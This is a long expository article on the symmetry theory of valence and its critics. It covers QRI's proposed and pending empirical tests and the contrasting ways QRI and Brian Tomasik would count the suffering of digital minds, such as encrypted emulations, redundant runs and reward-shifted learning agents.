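The rectangle gains four symmetries because you can give it a quarter turn and then stretch it back into its old outline. If distances are part of what the shapes represent, the slanted shapes are no longer isomorphic to the experiences. If distances don't matter, the slanted shapes are still isomorphic, but then a square is no more symmetrical than a rectangle. Lewis's example doesn't refute the theory in either case, but it does show that we can't count the symmetries of an experience until we know whether it contains anything like distance.

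Lewis still worried that arbitrarily many sets of mathematical objects could represent the same experiences. The other commenter answered that isomorphic objects are equivalent in every mathematical respect. Once you ignore what the elements are, {Paris, Rome, London} is the same as {1, 2, 3}.

As bare lists, both have six symmetries, because you can put three things in six orders without changing which things are on the list. But if the distances between the cities matter, only one symmetry remains, because all three distances are different and any swap changes something. The commenter was right that two objects isomorphic to the *whole* of an experience must be equally symmetrical, but nobody has said what the whole includes. In *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?*, Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) observed that researchers had several promising ways to represent experience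 mathematically but no explicit definition of a mathematical structure of experience. They proposed one, more than six years after Lewis asked his question.

QRI now concedes that the symmetry theory would be ill-defined if the choice of object were arbitrary. In 2024 Johnson suggested that once we know the right ontology, the right physical substrate and its boundaries, the object may be the physical description of that substrate, which would leave nothing to choose. Until then, QRI says, one can prefer whichever construction transforms the data least, and plausible candidates are unlikely to differ dramatically in symmetry. But adding a few distances can reduce the number of symmetries from six to one, which is a fairly dramatic difference, though a less strict measure than the exact count might vary less.

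A later critic told Johnson that he knew of no transformation, apart from doing nothing, that leaves a brain or an experience unchanged. Swapping the front and back of the brain certainly doesn't. Johnson replied that the right measure of symmetry should be obvious once someone has a full theory of consciousness. He granted that his proposal was, for now, a "dependent formalism" and depended on something that didn't exist yet.

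### Too simple to be true?

AlexMennen, who hadn't read the book, called the symmetry theory "wildly implausible". He had seen many claims that some feature of experience is really some simple quantity. Other people had told him that goodness is complexity, which is close to the opposite of symmetry, so at least one of the two theories must be wrong. He thought such theories never gained real empirical support, whatever their proponents said. For instance, defenders of integrated information theory like to cite the cerebrum's higher Φ than the cerebellum's, a comparison of two data points, yet they kept the theory despite counterexamples such as his grid of transistors. He was almost certain that the symmetry theory had trivial counterexamples too, and said he wouldn't take it seriously even if Johnson reported substantial evidence.

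Johnson found it ironic to hear this from someone who hadn't read him, since a significant part of his book explains why an approach like Tononi's can't work. He called AlexMennen's refusal to consider evidence anti-scientific, and said a critic who didn't want to read the book should ask for concrete predictions. AlexMennen explained that he had used Tononi's problems to illustrate a general suspicion, and hadn't meant that the symmetry theory inherits them.

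A poor record for theories of this type is a good reason to start out doubtful, but Johnson was right that it can't justify ignoring evidence in advance. Critics could find counterexamples to Tononi's theory because he had published a formula for Φ that anyone could apply to a grid of transistors. Nobody can do the same with the symmetry theory, because steps 1 to 4 don't yet produce an object for the transistors or for anything else. Its lack of known counterexamples therefore counts little in its favour.

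### Is symmetry what matters?

Tomasik said he hadn't read the book either. He thought symmetry was at most a small part of what he looked for when judging how much a physical system matters. He cared about things such as learning, preferences, mental representations and the ability to introspect. He found theories like Tononi's slightly useful because they add to the ways of comparing minds. He listed the degree of integrated information alongside the number of neurons and the number of ATP molecules (the cell's fuel) that a brain uses per second.

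A realist can reply that Johnson was trying to discover what pleasantness is, and that Tomasik's preferences have no bearing on that. But if a patient's experience scored very high for symmetry while the patient was screaming for the doctors to stop, nearly everyone would believe the patient. QRI would presumably say that this can't happen, or that someone had measured the wrong object. Either answer makes the patient's preferences and reports the final test, and those are what Tomasik said he cared about.

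Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later reviewed Johnson's book in detail and was kinder to most of it than AlexMennen. She found qualia formalism broadly plausible, thought valence realism worth investigating, and agreed that a theory of consciousness would probably have to solve Johnson's eight problems. But she typed "NO PLEASE STOP" in her notes when she got to symmetry.

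Taylor's disagreement began with Johnson's first step, which was to take physics as given and look for consciousness inside it. She objected that people built physics out of observations, and that observations are experiences. Physicists have to connect a theory with what someone sees on a dial, so they need at least a rough theory of experience before they have any physics. She wanted the finished theory to count the scientists' own observations as experiences.

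Taylor also thought that Johnson jumped from the symmetry of physical things to the symmetry of experience without explaining the levels in between, such as chemistry, neurons and psychology. If physical symmetry were enough, a uniform rock would be happy. Johnson can say that a rock may have no experience to represent, but steps 2 and 3, which are supposed to establish that, were unfinished. He replied that symmetry often appears at several scales at once, so it might connect the levels. He hoped the theory could develop that way, but Taylor's objection was that the book hadn't explained the connection.

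Finally, Taylor thought it would be a bad idea to maximise symmetry, because she values what is interesting, and interesting things tend to be complex. This is an objection to making pleasure the only goal, and someone could share it while accepting that pleasure is symmetry. Johnson answered that his book didn't propose making pleasure the only goal, and said he had since moved away from hedonistic utilitarianism toward virtue ethics.

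Boredom is a more direct problem for the theory, because people soon tire of looking at even the most symmetrical cathedral. Gómez-Emilsson's explanation is that the brain notices it isn't learning anything and adds dissonance to make us move on. He may be right, but if pleasure counts as a sign of symmetry in the experience and boredom as a sign of added dissonance, neither reaction can count against the theory without an independent measure of that symmetry.

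### Johnson's demand, applied to QRI

Johnson had asked FRI for a theory that settles disputes about suffering in a principled way and starts from physical facts. QRI has an advantage on the second requirement. A shaken bag of popcorn has the same electromagnetic field whoever observes it, and describing that field doesn't require interpreting what the popcorn's movements represent. If experience depends on the field, the popcorn can't count as being tortured under one interpretation but not another.

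The choices come back at step 2. In 2017 Johnson and Gómez-Emilsson hadn't agreed on which part of physics contributes to experience. If one QRI researcher had looked for quantum coherence in a crab's nervous system and another had looked at its electromagnetic field, they could have reached opposite conclusions about the crab, with no agreed way to decide between them. This closely resembles the intuition duels Johnson objected to, except that both researchers would think one of them was mistaken.

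For a realist, these choices are hypotheses that evidence could eventually support or undermine. But evidence about pleasantness must come largely from people who can say how they feel, and two versions of the theory might agree about all of those people yet disagree about crabs. QRI advises preferring the construction with the smallest transformation, measured by the length of its shortest description, and this rule could decide between the versions. The result would, however, depend on the language chosen for the description, as it does with the nearly identical measure Tomasik used to weigh interpretations of a computer.

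Scientists often choose the simpler of two theories that fit the data, and a realist can reasonably treat simplicity as a guide to the truth about the crab. But someone first has to carry out steps 2 to 4 for a crab. Until then, a QRI researcher who wants to know whether it is in pain has to study its nervous system and behaviour and compare them with ours, as Tomasik would.

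## Has the symmetry theory of valence been confirmed?

The symmetry theory of valence has not been confirmed. Johnson had written that the best way to prove a proper system of alchemy possible was to invent chemistry. QRI has since made detailed predictions, written software for analysing brain scans and collected many reports of meditation and drug experiences. But its 2020 overview, its wiki and its latest research report, from October 2026, don't describe any experiment that compared the harmony of people's brain activity with how good they felt. The wiki's article on the theory cites only Johnson's 2016 book and a private conversation with him in 2024.

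### The test announced in 2017

Johnson proposed three tests in his book, which the Qualia Research Institute summarises in its wiki. The first would check whether brain states are easier to compress when people feel better. The second would send signals directly into the brain to see whether harmonious ones feel better than discordant ones. The third was a cheaper version of the second that used the vagus nerve, which connects the brain to the heart, lungs and gut.

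QRI put more work into a later idea. At a conference in 2017, Gómez-Emilsson heard the neuroscientist Selen Atasoy explain "connectome harmonics". When a metal plate sprinkled with sand vibrates at one of its natural frequencies, the sand gathers into a pattern specific to that frequency. Atasoy had calculated similar patterns, or harmonics, for the brain from a map of its connections, and could then describe a person's brain activity as a mixture of them, much as a chord is a mixture of notes.

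Gómez-Emilsson (2017), in *Quantifying Bliss*, proposed to read a person's mood from the mixture:

1. Scan the brain with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, and work out how strong each harmonic is. Any activity that the harmonics can't account for is noise.
2. Compare every pair of harmonics. If their frequencies are close enough to clash, as two neighbouring piano keys do, the pair adds to the dissonance. How much it adds depends on the weaker of the two.
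3. Subtract the dissonance from all the interactions that could have occurred. The remainder is consonance.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a brain has three harmonics with strengths of 5, 3 and 2, and each pair is weighted by the strength of its weaker member. The weights are 3, 2 and 2, which total 7. If only the two weaker harmonics clash, the dissonance is 2 and the consonance is 5.

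This calculation doesn't measure symmetry directly. It counts two unrelated harmonics as consonant as long as they don't clash, so the score is only a rough proxy for the symmetry in Johnson's theory.

Gómez-Emilsson predicted that consonance would be highly correlated with pleasure and dissonance with suffering. Noise would go with feeling neither good nor bad, as if a fog covered every emotion. He also predicted that emotions that feel alike would have similar scores, and he made a set of predictions about drugs:

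| Drug | Consonance | Dissonance | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychedelics | High | High | Low |
| MDMA | High, at high frequencies | Low | Low |
| SSRIs (common antidepressants), ibuprofen, aspirin | Reduced | Reduced | Increased |
| Opioids, in euphoric doses | Increased at low frequencies | Reduced | Slightly increased |
| Stimulants | Increased at medium and high frequencies | Little change | Reduced |

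He announced all this in a talk on 7 June 2017, six weeks before the date on Johnson's critique. He explained on his blog, Qualia Computing, that he wanted to publish before anyone ran the experiment, so that he could later say either "called it!" or "at least I tried". This was good practice, and some of the predictions were bold. Few people would expect ibuprofen, a cheap and safe drug, to make the brain's harmonics noisier.

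These predictions could have failed. If people in misery had turned out to have plenty of consonance and little dissonance, that would have counted against the theory. But Gómez-Emilsson didn't say how strong a correlation he needed, or in how many people.

He also already had some results from Atasoy, who had found that psychedelics put more energy into the harmonics. He fairly called this a "retrodiction". She had also found that good moods went with high-frequency harmonics, and he said the theory could have predicted this too. That is doubtful, because the theory concerns how harmonics fit together, and he expected opioids to make people happy through low frequencies.

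### Evidence that fits the theory

In his 2020 overview, Gómez-Emilsson still planned to run the test. He said a positive result would validate the theory, but a negative one wouldn't invalidate it, because symmetry could appear in the brain in many other ways.

He was right that a negative result wouldn't be conclusive, since the score is several steps removed from the theory. But for the same reason, a positive result would be weaker evidence for the theory. Suppose you give the theory a 10% chance of being true, and you think there is an 80% chance that the scores will match people's moods if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false. A match should then raise your confidence to about 31%, and a mismatch should lower it to about 3%. If you then decide that the score is a poor measure of symmetry and reduce the 80% to 40%, a match should raise your confidence only to about 18%, and a mismatch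 should lower it to about 8%.

The overview also collects evidence that Gómez-Emilsson considered consistent with the theory. A 2019 study by Paul Dennison impressed him most. Dennison recorded the brain's electrical activity (EEG) during jhānas, states of deep, often blissful absorption that some Buddhist meditators reach. One recording contained a rhythm at 5.6 cycles per second and another at 11.23, almost exactly double, like a note and its octave. The activity resembled a seizure, but seizures usually lack this harmonic structure. Gómez-Emilsson said that without the symmetry theory the finding would be "super surprising and strange".

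The following year, he added in an email, which he published on Qualia Computing as *On Dark Rooms, Jhanas, Ecstasy, and the Symmetry Theory of Valence*, that the seizure-like activity doesn't seem to correspond directly to anything in experience. If so, it is weak evidence about what makes the experience pleasant.

He also cited recordings of people who had taken 5-MeO-DMT, a powerful psychedelic. Their brain activity was highly coherent, meaning that different areas were synchronized. But coherence alone isn't enough to distinguish good experiences from bad ones because, as he acknowledged, very unpleasant states can be highly coherent too, and people describe the drug as giving them either the best or the worst experience of their lives.

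Other evidence came from what people like to look at and listen to. Two notes a semitone apart produce a rapid throbbing that most listeners find rough, as Hermann von Helmholtz explained in the nineteenth century. But this is a fact about sounds rather than experiences, and familiarity with a musical style also affects which chords people enjoy. The evidence from pictures is less favourable to the theory. When psychologists made landscape photographs perfectly symmetrical, viewers clearly preferred the originals, although indirect measures showed positive associations with symmetry. As with jokes, QRI can answer that only the experience has to be symmetrical, but then neither the chords nor the landscapes test the theory.

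Gómez-Emilsson's best proposal was an experiment on the brain's pleasure centres. He thinks activating them feels good only because it brings large parts of the brain into harmony. If so, activating them while something else blocks the harmony should give no pleasure, and producing the harmony while they are inactive should feel good. Someone who thinks the pleasure centres matter in their own right would expect the opposite in both cases. The experiment would be hard to do in people, and the overview gives no results.

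### The 2021 thread

QRI planned to begin testing the theory in 2021. That year Johnson posted an introduction to it on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that suffering occurs if and only if there is dissonance in the brain, and that QRI had had "a full empirical theory of suffering" since 2017.

Abby Hoskin, a doctoral student in neuroscience, asked for the evidence. She proposed scanning people's brains while they did things that made them suffer or feel peaceful, and seeing whether QRI's dissonance score changed. She couldn't understand why QRI would be so confident before doing this. She also asked why it should feel good for brain areas with quite different functions to be in sync, since being out of sync can be useful, for example in keeping similar memories apart.

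Johnson replied that QRI had nothing peer-reviewed yet. Early results looked "fairly promising", and he hoped to have a paper under review within six months. He gave several reasons for the delay:

- QRI was short of money, and most of its work had depended on volunteers.
- Atasoy's software wasn't public, so QRI had to write its own version.
- Hoskin had suggested EEG as a cheaper method, but Johnson thought it couldn't locate activity in the brain precisely enough.
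- QRI still had to check its scoring method on recordings of sound before it could trust the method on brains.

Four years after the announcement, QRI hadn't yet confirmed that its method could detect dissonance in audio. So when Johnson called the theory empirical, he can only have meant that it was testable.

QRI was also looking for scans of extreme pleasure, from jhāna meditation and MDMA, rather than scans of suffering. Johnson said the team felt better analysing pleasure. He also expected pleasant states to be steadier, which matters because functional MRI is slow. But if blissful meditation is steadier than ordinary life, a high score might reflect the steadiness rather than the bliss. To rule this out, QRI would need scans of people in states that are equally steady but dull or painful.

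When readers asked for arguments about the theory itself, Gómez-Emilsson replied at length that the theory was easy to caricature, and that he had been sceptical himself until about three years of reflection, meditation and "exotic high-energy experiences" convinced him. He promised that it would become an obvious fit for the data to anyone who gave it enough benefit of the doubt, shared enough of QRI's assumptions and had a wide enough range of experience. One reader asked whether this meant people had to become more suggestible before they could understand the theory.

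Gómez-Emilsson recommends using the theory to guide meditation, by looking for parts of one's experience that are out of sync and smoothing them out. Someone who feels wonderful after doing this will probably describe the feeling as harmonious, whether or not the theory is true. Reports from people who have never heard of the theory would be better evidence. He also wrote that QRI would publish a large paper on its tests and hoped to publish its own EEG findings in 2022. QRI's wiki article on the theory cites neither.

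The post's certainty disappointed a reader who liked QRI's work. He would not have objected to a search for correlations between symmetry and mood, but Johnson had asserted that suffering and disharmony were the same thing. The reader worried that QRI wanted to prove the theory rather than test it. In another exchange, Johnson allowed that the theory might be false and still useful, because the brain might tend to reduce dissonance as part of how it works even if dissonance isn't what suffering *is*.

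This possibility limits what the scanner test could show. If the scores matched people's moods perfectly, Johnson could conclude that he had found what pleasure is, while Tomasik could accept every number and reply that harmony is one more thing that happens in human brains when life is going well. Jessica Taylor argued similarly in *a review of principia qualia* that we can learn little from such correlations without a broader theory of consciousness. A good match would still be a remarkable discovery about people, and doctors could use it without taking a side in the dispute.

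### Why isn't a dark room blissful?

A dark, silent room is about as uniform as surroundings can be, but most people who sit in one get bored. The blogger Scott Alexander discussed a version of this puzzle on Astral Codex Ten (2021). It began as an objection to the idea that brains try to minimise prediction errors, the mismatches between what they expect and what happens. If that idea were right, people would have no reason to leave an empty dark room, because nothing is more predictable.

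Alexander reported Gómez-Emilsson's surprising answer that sitting in a dark room is really great. In his email to Alexander, published on Qualia Computing, Gómez-Emilsson explained that the regularity of a person's inner state matters, not that of their surroundings. Most people don't expect to be sitting in the dark, so the room causes many prediction errors, which they feel as dissonance. Someone who meditates there often enough will come to expect the darkness and start to enjoy it.

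He said the same of a metronome, which is more regular than a symphony but much less enjoyable. Most people can't concentrate on it for long, whereas a symphony is unpredictable enough to hold their attention. He said he had concentrated well enough to find a single tone blissful, and another meditator told Alexander that metronomes could be pretty blissful too.

This answers the objection logically, because the theory never said that plain surroundings feel good. But the answer relies on the prediction errors that the rival theory already uses. To show that dissonance adds something to that theory, QRI would have to find cases where dissonance and prediction errors don't rise and fall together. Gómez-Emilsson thinks some drugs produce such cases by letting people feel wonderful while their brains make large errors. If QRI could measure both errors and dissonance in these people, it would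 have a real test.

Alexander remained interested in QRI's ideas. In Astral Codex Ten's *nick cammarata on jhana*, he mentioned "some strong objections" to them but thought that ordinary theories of reward had trouble explaining jhānas. Nick Cammarata, a meditator he had written about, described jhānas as intensely pleasurable but often forgot that he could enter one, even though pleasure normally makes people want to repeat what caused it. His experience is a good reason to look for a theory that separates pleasure from reward, but it doesn't show that the symmetry theory is the right one.

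### From 2023 to 2026

The Qualia Research Institute quotes Johnson's 2023 restatement of the theory, in which he wrote that calculating the exact size of an object's symmetry group may be "intractable for the foreseeable future". If so, researchers could not yet test the theory exactly, though they could still use rougher measures.

Other scientists have had some success with Atasoy's method. *Connectome harmonic decomposition of human brain dynamics reveals a landscape of consciousness* reports a pattern of harmonics that accompanies loss of consciousness, whether from anaesthesia or severe brain injury. The pattern reverses in people who have taken ketamine or LSD. Harmonics therefore seem to carry information about a person's state of consciousness, but this study wasn't about whether the state was pleasant.

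QRI's own research has moved away from the 2017 test. In the summer of 2026 it held a retreat in Tepoztlán, Mexico, for about 25 people, including scientists, artists and experienced meditators, to compare jhānas with the effects of 5-MeO-DMT. Gómez-Emilsson described the method on Qualia Computing in October. The team made animations from large numbers of simulated oscillators and varied the rule for how each one influenced its neighbours. Under one rule neighbours fall into step, and under another they push each other into opposite phases. Participants then rated how closely each animation resembled the states they had recently experienced. On 11 September, QRI published a comparison of all eight jhānas and the different levels of 5-MeO-DMT.

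The ratings may help to describe these states, but they don't test the symmetry theory. Participants judged how much an animation looked like an experience, which doesn't show whether the more symmetrical experiences felt better. QRI chose jhānas and 5-MeO-DMT partly because both are usually very pleasant and contain little information, the combination the theory predicts. A test would also need states that are orderly but unpleasant, or pleasant but complicated.

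Even the mathematics is still changing. During the October conference where he presented this work, Gómez-Emilsson had what he called a key new idea for modelling valence. It uses the Helmholtz decomposition, which splits a pattern of flow into a part that spreads out from or converges on points and a part that circulates. He says QRI will publish a more rigorous analysis of the retreat, then as much of the data as it can. Since 5-MeO-DMT can also be very unpleasant, the most useful comparison for the theory would be between good and bad experiences on the same dose.

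## How would each side count the suffering of digital minds?

To add up the suffering in a data centre, you would need to know which systems in it count, how many subjects there are, whether their states are good or bad, and how much weight each one should get. Tomasik addressed all four questions but left part of each answer to choice. QRI expects the facts to settle them, but hasn't finished the theory needed to determine those facts.

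Johnson's seventh objection was that FRI hadn't faced the consequences of its own view. If suffering is a kind of computation, he argued, some very odd things can suffer. He quoted examples from a talk by Scott Aaronson and asked FRI to respond to them. The philosophy student who had trouble with Johnson's account of QRI's approach found this objection hard to follow too. Johnson explained that people who think a computer could be conscious just by running the right code "should be prepared for a lot of very, very weird implications".

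A view can have weird implications and still be true, so we should ask how each side would respond to Aaronson's examples and whether QRI's response is any better.

### Which systems count?

Tomasik thinks a system counts if it runs the right sort of algorithm, whatever it is made of. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, he accepts minds built from Lego, or from a man in a closed room who manipulates symbols. He would even count a machine that carries out one step every million years. He had more trouble with a program that stores the position of every particle in your body in a list of numbers and keeps updating it, because it didn't look like a mind to him. He came to find it plausible that the list contained a mind too, because real particles also only change position, and we see a mind in their overall pattern.

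Tomasik was also willing to count machines that are nothing like us. Nick Bostrom had imagined a future society of brilliant machines that feel nothing, "a Disneyland with no children". Tomasik thought that a society so complex would have its own kind of consciousness. He pictured robotic aliens who visit Earth, find globs of tissue that lack alien-consciousness, and conclude that the planet is a wasteland to be filled with happy alien children. He admitted that the question was partly a matter of taste, but he leaned towards thinking that complex machine consciousness of any sort matters morally.

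One of Aaronson's examples is a giant lookup table that stores your brain's response to every possible sequence of inputs. Covering every input of just 1,000 bits, or about two lines of text, would take 2<sup>1000</sup> entries (about 10<sup>301</sup>), far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a robot with such a table would cry when insulted, just as you might.

Tomasik thought the robot was probably not conscious, because it finds the answer without going through the steps that produce it. In *Flavors of Computation* he gave the table a shallower consciousness, which fits his first answer if "not conscious" means "hardly conscious". Aaronson also asked why the table couldn't be conscious even when nobody is consulting it. Tomasik would answer that describing a computation isn't the same as performing it. He said that if Plato merely imagined a computation that corresponds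 to an emotion, nobody would feel the emotion unless Plato did. The suffering might instead occur when somebody fills in the table, since the obvious way to find out how your brain would respond is to emulate it.

Aaronson's favourite example came from his former student Andy Drucker and uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on scrambled data and produce a scrambled answer without unscrambling anything. Suppose a computer runs an emulation of your brain this way, and the only decryption key is in another galaxy. To anyone nearby, the computer would seem to be turning random strings into other random strings.

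A functionalist has good reason to count this emulation. The encryption hides its steps from onlookers, but each step still happens in scrambled form and leads to the next, and it would be odd if pain depended on where someone kept the key. Tomasik's formula for weighing interpretations doesn't clearly settle the question. If only the length of the translating program matters, the emulation may keep most of its weight, because a short program could try every possible key until the result made sense. If slow translations also lose weight, the emulation could count for almost nothing, since the search might take longer than the age of the universe. Tomasik didn't mind having to choose, and the "free parameters" he mentioned to Sotala included how to rule on Aaronson's cases.

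Encryption is a simpler problem for Johnson, because he looked at what a machine physically does, not which program it runs. A chip moves charges around in much the same way whether or not the data are encrypted. But the same program can run on very different physical systems. Aaronson mentions the old idea of each person on Earth acting as one neuron and passing pieces of paper around. That crowd and a chip might run the same emulation, but their electromagnetic fields would have little in common. On QRI's approach, they could therefore differ completely in what they feel, if they feel anything, and an emulated person's screams would be poor evidence of pain.

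This doesn't rule out conscious computers. In 2018 Johnson still hoped for principles that would be exactly true of humans, dogs, aliens and conscious AIs. David Pearce, who like QRI thinks that consciousness belongs to physics and not to programs, is much more sceptical. Vinding, in *Conversation with David Pearce about digital sentience and the binding problem*, drew out his reasons, which go roughly like this:

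1. A person's experience is unified. Someone watching football sees several players at once, not billions of separate specks.
2. Experience is identical with something physical, so a unified experience must be a unified physical state.
3. The bits in a digital computer are separate from one another. Even if each bit were a speck of experience, running a program wouldn't join the specks into a subject.
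4. Only quantum coherent states are unified in the right way.

This argument could also apply to brains, because neurons are separate from one another too. Pearce therefore has to suppose that the brain's neurons form coherent quantum states for extremely short times. He agrees that the idea sounds crazy, but says that an experiment could refute it, unlike most theories of consciousness. Vinding pointed out that one can accept the rest of the argument and stay open-minded about quantum coherence.

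Tomasik would object earlier, at step 2. If his story about the visual cortex and its text messages roughly explains why people believe their experience is unified, that belief doesn't require a unified physical state, and a computer could hold it for the same reasons. Pearce would say that he isn't relying on a report, since he can see the whole football pitch. The two sides again disagree about whether introspection can be wrong about something so basic.

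Gómez-Emilsson has a different argument for a similar conclusion. In 2022 he argued on Qualia Computing that digital computers will stay unconscious until they compute with physical fields that have boundaries. In 2023 he and Chris Percy proposed that the brain's electromagnetic field can close off into separate pockets, and that each pocket could be one mind. Their proposal offers an answer to where one mind stops, which QRI couldn't answer in 2017. But chips have electromagnetic fields as well, so he has to show that their fields don't form pockets, or that any pockets they form don't matter.

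In the 2018 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter sorted the two camps by asking whether there is something objective and precise behind our intuitive notion of pleasure and suffering, and whether it is useful to judge possible futures by looking for computations that exhibit pleasure and suffering.

| | Is suffering objective and precise? | Should we look for it in computations? |
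|---|---|---|
| Tomasik | No | Yes |
| Johnson | Yes | No |
| The commenter | No | No |

Johnson accepted his place in this scheme. The commenter, who was roughly an eliminativist, was "at a loss" about what to do instead.

The commenter also doubted that a theory of experience, even a precise one, would apply to every kind of matter. The molecules in an ice crystal line up along the same directions, which can be stated precisely. When the ice melts, those directions no longer exist, and it makes no sense to ask which way the water points. Similarly, a theory might describe qualia perfectly in animals on Earth but not apply to the strange arrangements of matter that an advanced civilisation would build.

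Johnson had made a similar point against FRI about the word "suffering", but he thought "qualia" was more like "electromagnetism", which physicists can apply anywhere. When the commenter asked why, Johnson said that the alternative was incoherent and that his view led to predictions he expected to come true. Those predictions were about brains, so even if they all came true, we would still have to find out whether the theory works for computers. A QRI researcher who says that computers feel nothing is assuming that it does, just as much as one who says that they suffer.

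### One sufferer or three?

Suppose a computer runs an emulation of someone in pain three times and uses the majority result, so that one faulty run can't spoil the output. Aaronson asked whether this would create three copies of the person's consciousness. Let one run on its own have a value of −100.

In 2016 Tomasik suggested giving "equal weight to all the saliently instantiated versions of your brain". Under that rule there are three sufferers and a total of −300. But he admitted that the rule doesn't define what counts as an instance. An engineer might call the extra runs backups of a single mind, which would make one sufferer and a total of −100.

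A thought experiment by Bostrom, which Tomasik discusses in Reducing Suffering's *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?*, helps to choose between these answers. In it, a conscious mind runs on a computer with thick wires. Someone slides an insulator down the middle of every wire, so that two thin circuits each do what one thick circuit did before. The mind notices nothing, but Bostrom thinks it has become two minds, because a change to one half would no longer affect the other. Paul Almond thinks the thickness of the wires mattered even before the split, and that a mind with more redundant hardware has more value.

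On Bostrom's test, the number of sufferers depends on when the computer takes a vote among its three runs. If it votes only at the end, the runs do not influence each other and there are three minds. If it votes after every step and restarts all three runs from the winning result, an error in one run disappears at the next vote, while an error shared by two runs spreads to the third. The runs are then much more like parts of one mind. In an intermediate case, such as insulating only half of Bostrom's wires, the natural answer may be about one and a half minds, and Tomasik was prepared to accept fractions.

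He also noticed that giving bigger minds more weight avoids the problem. A mind that uses three times as much processing as an ordinary one then counts the same as three ordinary minds, so nobody has to decide how many minds there are.

| Assumption | Subjects | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Tomasik, if each run is a separate instance | 3 | −300 |
| Tomasik, if the extra runs are backups within one mind | 1 | −100 |
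| Tomasik, if there is one mind and its weight grows with the processing | 1 | −300 |
| QRI, if each run produces its own equally painful experience | 3 | −300 |
| QRI, if digital hardware produces no unified experience | 0 | 0 |

For QRI, the number of subjects is the number of bounded physical objects of the right kind, which nobody can determine from the program. If a single boundary enclosed all three runs, there would be one subject, but its experience might be quite unlike that of any single run, because it would depend on the symmetry of the whole. Unlike Tomasik, who can choose among his three rows, a QRI researcher has to find out which row is true, and so far has no way to do so.

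Aaronson also described a quantum computer that runs your emulated brain forwards and then backwards. Programmers have an ordinary reason to do this, because it clears away leftover data. The computer ends in the state it started in. Did the emulation have its experiences once, twice, or, because the two passes cancel out, not at all?

Johnson wrote that if suffering is computable, it may also be "uncomputable/reversible", which would suggest that s-risks aren't as serious as FRI thinks.

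The conclusion doesn't follow, because running a computation backwards clears its results from memory but doesn't change the fact that it ran. If the forward pass was worth −100 and the backward pass feels the same, the total is −200. In Reducing Suffering's *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics?*, Tomasik presumed that an operation resembling sentience matters just as much in reverse, though he put a question mark after the claim. If the backward pass feels like nothing, the total is still −100. To cancel the pain, the backward pass would have to be worth +100, and Johnson gave no reason to think that reversing a painful computation produces pleasure.

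The "not at all" answer would help Johnson more, but it implies that whether an emulation was in agony at noon depends on whether an engineer decided to reverse it at one o'clock. It also means judging the computation only by its overall input and output, an approach to minds Tomasik had already rejected when he refused to treat the lookup table as a person.

Reversible computing could even make s-risks worse. Erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules of heat at room temperature. A computer that reverses its steps instead of erasing bits can in principle avoid releasing this heat, so a civilisation could run more emulations on the same energy.

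The word "uncomputable" may have caused some of the trouble. It usually describes a problem that no program can solve. If suffering were uncomputable in that sense, digital computers couldn't produce it, and many s-risks would shrink. But a program that a computer runs forwards and then backwards is computable in that sense.

QRI also has to account for minds run in reverse. The commenter in the 2018 thread granted that physics gives clear answers about duplicate and encrypted minds, but objected that one could in principle isolate a conscious being, made of any matter QRI chose, and run its physics in reverse. Johnson replied that different physical theories would handle this differently, and that it seemed "pretty trivial" to him. FRI could equally have replied that different functional theories handle Aaronson's cases differently.

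### Are their states good or bad?

An agent that chooses between two rooms at every step, forever, can illustrate the shift in rewards that Tomasik and Sören discussed. It receives a reward of −3 for each step in room A and −1 for each step in room B. The agent discounts future rewards by *γ* = 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. Staying in a room forever is worth *r*/(1 − *γ*), where *r* is the reward per step.

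Now add *b* = 5 to every reward. The value of each room rises by

5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = *b*/(1 − *γ*) = 5/0.1 = 50.

| | Reward | Value | Reward after adding 5 | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | −3 | −30 | 2 | 20 |
| Room B | −1 | −10 | 4 | 40 |

Room B is better by 20 in both cases, so the agent always chooses it. However long someone watched the agent, they couldn't tell whether it was putting up with the less awful of two rooms or enjoying the nicer one.

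The two versions would behave differently if the agent could switch itself off, with a value of 0 from then on. With the original rewards it would switch itself off at once, since 0 is better than −10, and with the new ones it would keep running. Perhaps, then, a life is neutral when the agent is indifferent to whether it continues. Tomasik had considered this idea and disliked it, saying that he would still feel the difference between pain and pleasure if he knew exactly when he was going to die, and that a simple learning agent has no concept of death.

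The temporal difference error, which Peter Dayan suggested to Sören, does better in one respect, because adding 5 to every reward doesn't change it. The reward goes up by 5 and the discounted value of the next situation by 0.9 × 50 = 45, but the value of the present situation goes up by 50, so the changes cancel. But the error averages zero once an agent knows what to expect, so an agent that had learned to expect constant torture would count as neither happy nor unhappy.

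Tomasik concluded that human knowledge and judgments must supply the richer context that determines whether an agent's life is good or bad. He added that people who reject realism about qualia already knew that the sign and size of an organism's welfare are "things we make up". He also wondered whether the distinction between a good and a bad life makes sense only for minds that can judge their own lives.

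In practice, context can help considerably in interpreting behaviour. In his Reducing Suffering essay, Tomasik considers a video-game character that runs away when you shoot it. Nothing in its code would produce the thought that it loves bullets and is spacing them out to savour each one, and even a character that was saving bullets for later wouldn't want one now. This is good evidence that being shot is worse for the character than being left alone, but it doesn't show that the character's life is bad overall, any more than the agent's preference for room B does.

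If QRI is right, whether an experience is positive or negative is a fact about the experience, and changing the numbers in an agent's memory would matter only if it changed the physics enough to change how the agent feels. In 2018 Johnson said he suspected that every conscious experience has a valence, much as every particle has a charge or spin. This view removes the ambiguity in principle, but applying it would require both a mathematical object representing the machine's experience and a formula for pain, and QRI has neither.

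Pearce doubts that even conscious machines would feel pleasure or pain. He told Vinding that if quantum computers turned out to have experiences, he would no more expect those experiences to be pleasant or painful than to taste of garlic. When Vinding asked whether pain might prove as useful to machines as it has to animals, Pearce said he was only guessing. So Johnson and Pearce agree that there is a fact about what a conscious machine would feel, but disagree about whether any of its experiences would be good or bad.

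### How much does each one weigh?

Tomasik was "genuinely undecided" about whether suffering matters more in a bigger brain. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons and a bee's has about 950,000, so if only neurons mattered, one person would count as much as 105,000 bees. Tomasik thought this undervalued bees, partly because evolution has made their brains so efficient. In his other essay, he gave numbers that he said he was making up, which put a chicken within a factor of 4 of a human and an insect within a factor of 150.

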